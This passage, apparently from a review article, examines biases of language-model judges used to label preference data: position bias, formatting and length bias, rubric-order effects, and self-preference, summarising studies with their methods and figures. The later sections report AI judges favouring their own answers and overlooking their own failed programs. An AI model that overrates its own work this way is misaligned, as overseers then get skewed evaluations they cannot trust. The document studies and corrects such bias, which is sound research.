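If the assumption holds, developers may not need to judge every pair twice. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the answer named first also comes first in the prompt. The three log-odds add up to (q_A − q_B + b) + (q_B − q_C + b) + (q_C − q_A + b) = 3b, because the qualities cancel and leave only the bonus. Cai and colleagues derive a general version of this condition and use it to rank models. In their experiments, when five order-sensitive judges saw nearly all pairs in one order, rankings that ignored the order got much worse, while those that included a position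 term stayed stable on three benchmarks.

Other developers discard every pair whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped, or record it as a tie. If the two verdicts in the example are independent draws, A wins both times in 0.92 × 0.18 ≈ 16.6% of cases and B wins both times in 0.08 × 0.82 ≈ 6.6%. A developer who discards the rest keeps only 23% of such pairs, compared with 53% for an unbiased judge. If the judge always returned its more probable verdict, the verdict would change on every one of these pairs and the developer would keep none.

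The surviving pairs favour neither position. A wins 73% of them, as it would with an unbiased judge asked twice, because the bonus cancels when one multiplies the odds. However, the method keeps 88% of pairs with a true advantage of 4 and only 23% of those with an advantage of 0.5. The training set therefore fills up with easy comparisons and gives the reward model little training in the fine distinctions it must make when the policy's answers are similar.

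Averaging is therefore better for soft labels, since it keeps the close pairs and gives them suitably weak labels. Averaging log-odds is better still where they are available. Discarding contradictory pairs makes more sense for hard labels, because they would otherwise enter the data as confident choices.

### How much do judges differ?

Zhang and colleagues fitted their model to three judges, which compared machine-written news summaries from the SummEval dataset. The main experiments used 1,000 pairs. The prompt allowed ties and required a single-letter answer without reasoning.

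In their notation, the log-odds change by twice the fitted bias, so a bonus of 2 corresponds to a bias of 1. Negative values mean the judge favours the second answer.

| Judge | Fitted bias | Log-odds bonus for second place | Pairs whose verdict changed with the order | Second place chosen both times | First place chosen both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 0.22 | 142 | 68 | 38 |
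| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 1.14 | 329 | 273 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 4.70 | 908 | 794 | 1 |

If all 1,000 pairs went into these counts, the flip rates are about 14%, 33% and 91%. DeepSeek's fitted bias is compatible with zero, but Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly compared the summaries. A summary shown first would need a true advantage of 4.7 for Haiku to choose it half the time, and an unbiased judge would choose a summary with that advantage 99% of the time.

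The fitted values may be too low for strong biases. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge with a bias of 2.0, their method estimated 1.40. On the other hand, both summaries in a pair describe the same article, so many pairs are probably close in quality, and a judge that reasons before choosing might do better. Still, the result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is unlikely to be limited to one experiment, because Cai and colleagues also chose it as one of five order-sensitive judges from a set of 21.

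Combining several judges can cancel opposing position biases, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but not with these three, since all of them favour the answer shown second. Developers need to swap the order of the answers for a panel of judges, just as they would for a single judge.

### Position bias without a second answer

Xu and colleagues found that order can matter even when a judge scores one answer at a time. They studied rubrics that describe what each score from 1 to 5 means. A judge using such a rubric is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and it may favour a score because of its place in the list.

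To separate the effect of an option's position from that of its score, Xu and colleagues gave six open-weight judges the same rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. Without position bias, a judge should select each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B selected the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, selecting it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B's selections were almost even.

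These shifts matter when developers use the scores to choose between answers. With four candidate answers per prompt, changing the order of the rubric changed which one scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. When judges scored several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

To reduce order bias, Xu and colleagues score each answer under several random orders and average the results. With ten orders, GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human scores on SummEval rose by 0.083 compared with ten runs in the usual order. The nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B gained only 0.018. For judges that benefit, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%, with each order requiring one call per answer.

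The numbers in a scoring rubric can also influence a judge. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubrics, so that a description that had earned a 5 earned a 1, and then converted the scores back. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same verdicts either way. To allow for ordinary inconsistency, the study compared the result with two identical runs of the same judge. In 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversal never improved agreement, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on three of the benchmarks.

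### Why swapping can't remove style bias

Style bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer for its length, format or tone, whatever its content. In the log-odds model it adds another term, s, which is positive when A has the style the judge likes and negative when B has it:

log-odds of A = q + s ± b

Swapping the answers changes the sign in front of b but not s, because an answer keeps its style in either position. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders gives q + s, not q. If A has a true advantage of 0.5 and B's formatting is worth 1, the average is −0.5, and a judge with no position bias chooses A with probability 0.38 in both orders. A judge can therefore be highly consistent across positions and still have style bias.

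Zhang and colleagues propose extending their swap method to differences in length and formatting. This wouldn't work for a simple preference for long answers, because a judge with that preference would pick the longer answer in both orders, just as it would if that answer were better. To measure style bias, researchers have to change the style while keeping the content fixed.

### Formatting, length and order on the same judges

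Between April and June 2025, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether five judges favoured Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other in plain prose, so the right verdict was a tie. Every pair appeared in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown answer minus the share for the prose answer, so 0 means no overall preference and 1 means Markdown always wins.

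Soumik tested the effect of position by showing each judge the same answer twice. To test the effect of length, Soumik had the judges compare a short answer with an expanded version that added no new facts.

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
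| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

No judge's position score exceeded 0.04, but the formatting scores were much larger. Without ties, a score of 0.76 would mean that Markdown won 88% of the time, a log-odds bonus of about 2. That is as large as the position bonus in the worked example.

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, in which case preferring it would not be a bias. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73–97% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 53%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so this is a very rough baseline, but it suggests that most of the judges choose Markdown more often than people do.

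The preference for formatted answers also depends on the subject. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the strongest possible preference for formatting, a score of 1.00. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). Some of this may be good judgment, since structure is more useful in a derivation than in a story. But when two answers contain the same derivation, a label that favours the formatted one can't reflect a difference in correctness.

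The direction of length bias differs between judges. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers, while Llama and the Gemini models preferred padded ones. The judges that preferred padding may also consider content. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version over the shortened one at least 88% of the time. Penalising length for every judge would therefore make Claude's bias worse, and could also penalise answers that are longer because they are more complete.

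### Why does position bias look so small here?

Soumik describes position bias as negligible, which seems hard to reconcile with the flip rate of about 91% that Zhang and colleagues report for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Soumik's test used identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could easily call a tie, which counts as zero bias. Zhang and colleagues used summaries that differed from each other, so their judges usually had to choose one. They also tested different models and asked for only a letter, whereas Soumik's basic prompt asked for reasoning.

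Soumik's results on MT-Bench also show more sensitivity to order than the score of 0.04 implies. The swapping method recorded a tie when a verdict changed with the order, which turned roughly 8 to 17 decisive verdicts per 100 into ties compared with single calls, depending on the judge. About two-thirds of the lost verdicts had favoured the answer shown first. Some of these flips must be noise, but an unbiased judge would lose verdicts for either position at about the same rate. The judges therefore probably had a mild preference for the first answer that didn't show up when the answers were identical.

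The low position scores are therefore good evidence that these five judges don't choose a position regardless of what the answers say, but the scores do little to rule out an effect of order on close pairs.

### Adding a cue to the worse answer

A preference between two equally good answers does limited harm, because neither label is really wrong. The problem is more serious if style can make a judge choose a worse answer. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this for 12 kinds of bias with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench.

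Zhou and colleagues started from pairs that people had labelled. For most style biases, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash add a feature, such as an assertive tone, to the rejected answer and remove it from the preferred one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the new pairs, and they kept those where it still chose the answer that people had preferred. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

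bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that were right and become wrong / verdicts that were right

These are the rates for five of the 18 judges and reward models, in per cent:

| Change that favours the worse answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.2 | 30.5 | 13.0 | 41.2 | 66.0 |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 22.4 | 41.1 |
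| Assertive tone | 5.9 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 17.7 | 35.3 |
| Positive emotional tone | 5.5 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 10.6 | 22.3 |
| Citations and authorities | 3.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 12.9 | 28.2 |
| Claim that most people prefer it | 19.5 | 8.8 | 22.6 | 21.7 | 43.6 |
| First place in the prompt | 9.6 | 9.1 | 25.4 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| All 12 biases | 10.2 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 22.2 | 35.2 |

The stronger models are less affected by most cues, but each is still vulnerable to particular ones. Length easily changes the verdicts of OpenAI's o4-mini, and formatting easily changes those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Judges trained specifically for evaluation were often worse than general models. One of them, Prometheus-7B-V2.0, had the highest overall rate, 42.4%.

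The rates for the best judges exaggerate the harm because they count only the verdicts that got worse. Across all the tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Much of its apparent sensitivity looks like inconsistency. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and 118 wrong ones became correct. Its bias was strong enough to push its accuracy from 69.1% to 47.6%, which is below chance.

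Two features of the benchmark can instead hide bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest preference for Markdown in Soumik's test, filtered the pairs. If good formatting made it choose the worse answer, the pair was removed, so the remaining pairs may understate any bias that other judges share with it. The position test puts the better answer first, then moves it to second place. This detects a preference for first place, but a judge that always favours second place, as Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly did, would look robust.

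Reward models have the same weakness, even though they score answers separately. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models had almost the same accuracy on the original pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%, but bias sensitivity rates of 23.3% and 11.4%. A developer who tested only accuracy would not have known which model's scores are easier to distort with style.

### Biases that people don't share

Any such test depends on a list of suspected biases. *Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 study from Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead looks for biases in cases where judges and people disagree. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, it began with 1,830 cases from five public datasets in which the human assessments and the judges' verdicts were unanimously at odds. It then tested five presentation features that these cases suggested. The average shares of verdicts that reversed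 after a rewrite were:

- 28.6% for a comprehensive list
- 19.6% for a focus on implementation
- 15.4% for a professional tone
- 8.3% for technical jargon
- 7.9% for a narrative structure

GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when an answer became a comprehensive list, and in 36.6% of separate tests that changed an answer's length. Soumik found GPT-4o nearly neutral on both formatting and length, but Soumik's score measures net preference, so opposite preferences cancel. GPT-4o scored +0.40 for Markdown on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing, with an average of +0.10 across all tasks. The results may also differ because a comprehensive list can seem to cover more than the original answer, whereas Soumik tried to keep the content the same. A developer checking whether formatting affects GPT-4o's verdicts should therefore look at results for each kind of task rather than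 the average.

Because the method starts from cases where judges disagree with people, researchers are less likely to call a shared and reasonable preference a bias. For the same reason, the method can't find errors that judges and people share, such as the tendency to miss factual mistakes in assertive answers, which Hosking and colleagues found in crowdworkers.

*BiasScope* (2026) uses language models to search automatically for new biases in judges. It led to JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of an existing benchmark, on which even strong judges were wrong more than half the time. The benchmark is designed to be difficult for judges, so this is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary labels. But the work does show that a judge can pass tests for the familiar biases and still have others.

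### Which repairs work, and at what cost?

Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias. The table shows how often the judge agreed with human labels when given a basic prompt and when using three of these methods. Each cell gives the result for MT-Bench first, then the result for LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The combined method has the judge reason and score five criteria, with the answers shown in both orders.

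| Judge | Basic prompt | Swapping | Reasoning step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

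Swapping the answers helped every judge at least slightly on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar, mainly because the two benchmarks treat ties differently. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but four of the five judges rarely did so with the basic prompt, so turning contradictory verdicts into ties often produced the right label. LLMBar has a correct winner for every pair, so every tie counts as a mistake.

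For training data, this overstates the harm from swapping. A developer who drops a tied LLMBar pair loses a useful example but doesn't train the reward model on a false label. Soumik's advice to avoid swapping on such pairs applies better to evaluation, where each pair needs a verdict, than to preference labels, where developers can do without some pairs.

Step-by-step reasoning needs only one call per pair, although the judge writes more text. It never lowered agreement on either benchmark, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on LLMBar by 13 points. It also reduced Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26, so developers who add reasoning to reduce one bias should check that they haven't increased another.

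The combined method produced the highest agreement with people on MT-Bench, 71.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Flash and Claude remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for Markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, so better agreement is not evidence that a repair has removed style bias.

Soumik puts the cost of the combined method at about $0.001 per pair with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, so labelling 100,000 pairs would cost about $100 with Gemini or $1,500 with Claude. Both per-pair costs are far below the $0.06 that Lee and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 in 2023.

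Soumik also recommends removing differences in formatting before the judge sees the answers, or telling the judge to ignore them. A program can easily strip Markdown, and this would remove the cue instead of relying on the judge to ignore it. But the experiments didn't test either measure, and stripping would also remove formatting that matters, such as a table the user had asked for. Another option is to estimate the effect of each style feature and subtract it from the verdict. EconoTimes reports that a regression of this kind in *Auditing the Judge* corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias, without retraining.

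Retraining the judge has a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs where the worse answer had a cue such as length or a confident tone. The bias sensitivity rate of Qwen2.5-7B, used as a judge that writes out its verdict, fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. Similar training without these pairs reduced it only to 20.7%. A reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 9.3% after training on these pairs, compared with 31.2% after ordinary training.

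But the retrained judges may have learned to penalize the style cues instead of ignoring them. The Llama reward model was right on 77.2% of the original pairs and on 83.7% of the pairs where the worse answer had been given an attractive style. A judge that ignored style should do about equally well on both. The likely reason for the gap is that the style cues added to the training data always came with a wrong or worse answer, so the model could learn to treat them as signs of a bad answer. It might then reject a good answer for being long or well formatted.

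Compared with ordinary training, accuracy was also 2.6 points lower on the original pairs and 4.0 points lower on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Scores on three other benchmarks rose slightly. A safer training set would also include pairs in which the better answer has the attractive style, so that style doesn't predict the label in either direction.

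## Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge that compares its own answer with another model's often picks its own. This counts as self-preference only if it happens more often than the quality of the answer warrants. Quality is hard to measure on the open-ended tasks that developers give to judges, so early studies counted many deserved wins as bias. When later studies added better controls, most but not all of the measured bias disappeared.

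Self-preference affects a preference label only when the judge wrote only one of the two answers. If it wrote both, the bias helps both equally. The bias therefore matters most when a dataset mixes answers from many models, as UltraFeedback does, and the judge is one of those models.

### Do judges recognise their own writing?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suspected that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles from two datasets that also contained human summaries. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a human, and asked in one prompt which was better and in another which it had written. They showed every pair in both orders.

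GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The other two models did worse, and Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by humans.

All three also preferred their own summaries. There was no human standard of quality, but indirect evidence suggested that some of this preference was undeserved. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, the two probabilities they give their own summaries should add up to 1. For each pair of models the sum was above 1, so on some articles both models preferred their own summary. They can't both be right, although they may have different preferences and write summaries that fit them.

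Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognition causes the preference by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. This relation was roughly linear and also held on the dataset the model hadn't trained on. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, showed the same relation, so fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to explain the result. The training didn't improve the summaries either, since judges slightly preferred those of the original models.

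This is weaker evidence about ordinary judges than it looks. The model was trained to answer "1" or "2" according to which summary was its own, and the question about quality takes the same kind of answer, so the model may have responded to it as it was trained to respond to the first question. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link as initial.

### Do they prefer text they find predictable?

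A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it. A language model writes by choosing tokens it considers probable, so its own text usually looks probable to it. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges favour low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it. A perplexity of 5 means the model was on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.

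One study measured self-preference against user votes from Chatbot Arena. When users preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 as judge agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When users preferred the other model's answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278 (42.5%). This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Three judges had negative differences, meaning they agreed with users more often when users preferred the other model's answer.

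However, an unbiased judge can score highly on this measure if its own answers are usually better. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 90% of pairs, and that users and the judge each identify the better answer 90% of the time, independently of each other. Half of the users' votes against GPT-4 are then mistakes. The judge agrees with 89% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, which gives a score of 0.39 without any self-preference. The 0.520 figure therefore can't show how much GPT-4 favours itself.

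The evidence on predictability comes from other models, because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4. Four of six older open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models', so authorship seemed to have no additional effect.

If this explanation is right, the bias also affects pairs in which both answers come from the same policy, because one of the two will usually be more predictable to the judge. Excluding the judge's own answers from the data therefore wouldn't remove the bias.

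### Which wins does a judge deserve?

A model that solves 90% of problems should usually prefer its own answer to that of a model that solves 50%. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using tasks with known answers: maths problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and short programs. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

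When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On pairs of maths answers where exactly one was right, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the task.

But when its own answer was wrong and the other one was right, the same Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong they tended to choose their own answer more often, especially on these two tasks.

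Open-ended tasks have no known answer to check against, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the score a judge gave its own answer with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answer's real quality. This avoids treating a high score as bias when the answer deserves it, but the result is only as reliable as the gold judgments.

Even when the correct answers are known, a figure such as 86% is hard to interpret without a comparison. A judge that got the problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right solution, and might have voted for a wrong answer just as often if another model had written it.

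### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, made that comparison. They call their control the evaluator quality baseline, and it works as follows:

1. Take a question x on which the judge J gave a worse answer than a reference model R.
2. Show J both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
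3. Find another model K whose answer to the same question was also worse than R's.
4. Put K's answer in place of J's, ask J again, and record the probability that it votes for K's answer.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If s_J(x, A, B) is the probability that J votes for answer A over answer B, and o_J, o_K and o_R are the three models' answers, the difference for one question is

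Δ(x) = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) − s_J(x, o_K, o_R)

The corrected self-preference is the average of Δ over all such questions. If several models gave a worse answer, their votes are averaged first. A judge that errs only because a question is hard should make the same mistake in both comparisons, so Δ should be near zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, *Beyond the Surface* and one other study. The table shows some of their results in percentage points. The third column can be calculated from the other two.

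| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, maths | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, following instructions | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 | 324 |
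| Llama 3.1-8B, truthfulness | 37.6 | 28.5 | +9.1 | 559 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |

On average, the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method had measured. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one.

The 89.6% is an average of relative reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the corrected score is negative. Counting those as exactly 100% would lower the average only to about 85%. The percentage mainly shows how much the older method overstated the bias. A judge that chose at random would vote for its own wrong answer half the time, and the older method would count all of those votes as self-preference. The bias that remains after the correction can still be large. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point difference in maths is based on only 20 examples, but its difference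 on factual questions was almost the same.

A significant bias remained in all six results on translation and truthfulness. It also remained for 7 of 11 judges on factual questions and 7 of 11 on programs, but for only 2 of 11 on maths. On instruction following, it remained for several judges and tended to be larger in the bigger Qwen models. No significant bias remained on news summaries, where the idea of self-recognition began. GPT-4 voted for the worse summary less often when it was its own than when it was another model's. However, the samples were small, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse.

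The two wrong answers may not be equally bad, which would distort the difference. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then only replacements from models of similar accuracy. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones. The risk of distortion is greater on open-ended tasks, where other models decide which answer is worse. If the replacement comes from a model related to the judge, the subtraction also removes any favour the judge shows to both its own answers and the related model's.

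### What happens when the answers are equally good?

The swap tests judges only on questions where they did badly. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines pairs of equally good answers, where a fair judge should not systematically prefer its own.

Twenty models answered 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge then saw its own answer next to an equal one in both orders. It scored a win for itself only if it chose its own answer both times. For comparison, the judge also saw equal pairs by two other models, with one answer named in advance as the target:

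self-preference = share of pairs its own answer won in both orders − share of pairs the target won in both orders

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score, 0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Of the 20 models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 disfavoured them, and 3 had scores close to zero.

Some of these scores mean little because the models were poor judges. Given 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, seven models chose the better one less than 80% of the time, and four of those were close to chance. Llama 3.2-3B's self-preference was −0.001 only because it almost never chose the same answer when the order was swapped. The 13 competent judges were still split. Six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three were in between.

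The direction of the measured bias depends heavily on the two models that set the standard of quality, GPT-5 and Gemini. If they score Claude's answers half a point too high, then in pairs that look equal, Claude's answer is slightly worse than its rival. Claude would then seem biased against itself if it chose the better answers. Similarly, LongCat's high score could be partly due to GPT-5 and Gemini underrating its answers.

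The standard is also fairly rough. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold for treating two answers as unequal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality. The automatic classification matched their groups on 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable for deliberately difficult cases but means that the experts disagreed with it on about a fifth of them.

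The comparison with other models' answers doesn't remove style bias either, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. Each answer in such a pair can be the target, so the target wins at most about half the time, however much the judge likes a particular style. The comparison instead corrects for how often the judge contradicts itself. If a judge likes bullet points and uses them in its own answers, its liking for them still counts as self-preference.

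### Do checkable criteria remove the bias?

A judge has less room for taste when it only has to decide whether an answer meets a definite criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this prevents self-preference. Twelve models both wrote and judged answers. The criteria were instructions such as "no commas" and unit tests for programs, all of which software could check. Pombal and colleagues took the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met:

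ratio = error rate on the judge's own failures / error rate on unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the simple instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1. On programs, they varied much more. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had 6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8 and Qwen3-235B had 0.8.

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges on programs, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It made few mistakes, but its ratio shows that it was far more likely to make one when a failed program was its own.

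GPT-5 writes better programs than most of the others, so its failures may be harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio stayed at about 14 in the two hardest groups, but was 7 in the next and 0 in the easiest. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group.

Unlike the swap by Roytburg and colleagues, this control does not compare GPT-5's failed programs with other models' failed programs for the same problems. When GPT-5's program fails, GPT-5 has already misunderstood that problem or overlooked something in it, and it may do the same as a judge. Other models' programs often fail on problems that GPT-5 can solve, where it can see the mistake. Without a fair comparison on the same problems, the ratio of 20 shows that GPT-5 is a poor check on its own code, but not that authorship is the reason.

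The results also varied on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people. No program can check these criteria, so the standard was the majority verdict of five judges. After correction for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 above the standard, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points above it. Two Llama 4 models were less likely to overrate their own failures than those of unrelated models.

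The most relevant result for preference labels is probably that judges showed much more self-preference when choosing between two answers than when using separate criteria, at least on the simple instructions. Placing the answers side by side may help a judge recognise its own. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was more strongly associated with self-recognition and answer length than with perplexity, which is evidence against predictability as the main cause.

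### What if the judge is told who wrote the answer?

Self-recognition is hard to study when the same text reveals both its author and its quality. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem with a task that involved no writing. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 single sentences about events, characters, settings and style, and repeated the task 30 times. They then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

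The selections contained none of the models' own wording, but each model's choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model out of ten 50.7% of the time.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher than the rest, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of authorship from the quality of each selection and the leniency of each judge. Among the eight judges that used enough of the scale to tell selections apart, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero.

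They then showed each judge one selection at a time, labelled as either its own or another language model's, with the label false half the time. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label. All ten judges favoured the "own" label, and most both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for the former, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the latter.

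The true author made no difference in this experiment, but the design almost guaranteed that result. Chae and colleagues paired selections that the same judge had scored similarly without labels, so the pairing would have removed any self-preference in those scores. The effect of the label doesn't have this problem, because it was measured on identical selections.

Labels also mattered for ordinary text, though less. When the ten models judged 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 on a 10-point scale. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

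Panickssery and colleagues had seen signs of the same effect in 2024. When they swapped the labels on one of their two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary wrongly labelled as their own. This bias is easy to avoid when collecting preference labels, since the judge doesn't need to know who wrote an answer. It matters more when a model criticises and revises its own drafts, because the conversation shows who wrote them.

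### How do other judges rank the same answer?

Another way to control for quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing the authors' names. The main measure, for each answer, is

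answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means that the author placed its answer higher than the others did. On average, the difference was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers:

| Judge | Answer rank bias (places) | Share of comparisons in which it ranked its own answer higher |
|---|---|---|
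| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.32 | 18.8% |

The two columns show again why a raw win rate is misleading. Qwen3.8-27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but slightly higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals, but the other judges already placed it second on average, so it could gain only about one place. It gained 0.97, and its true self-preference may be larger than that figure suggests.

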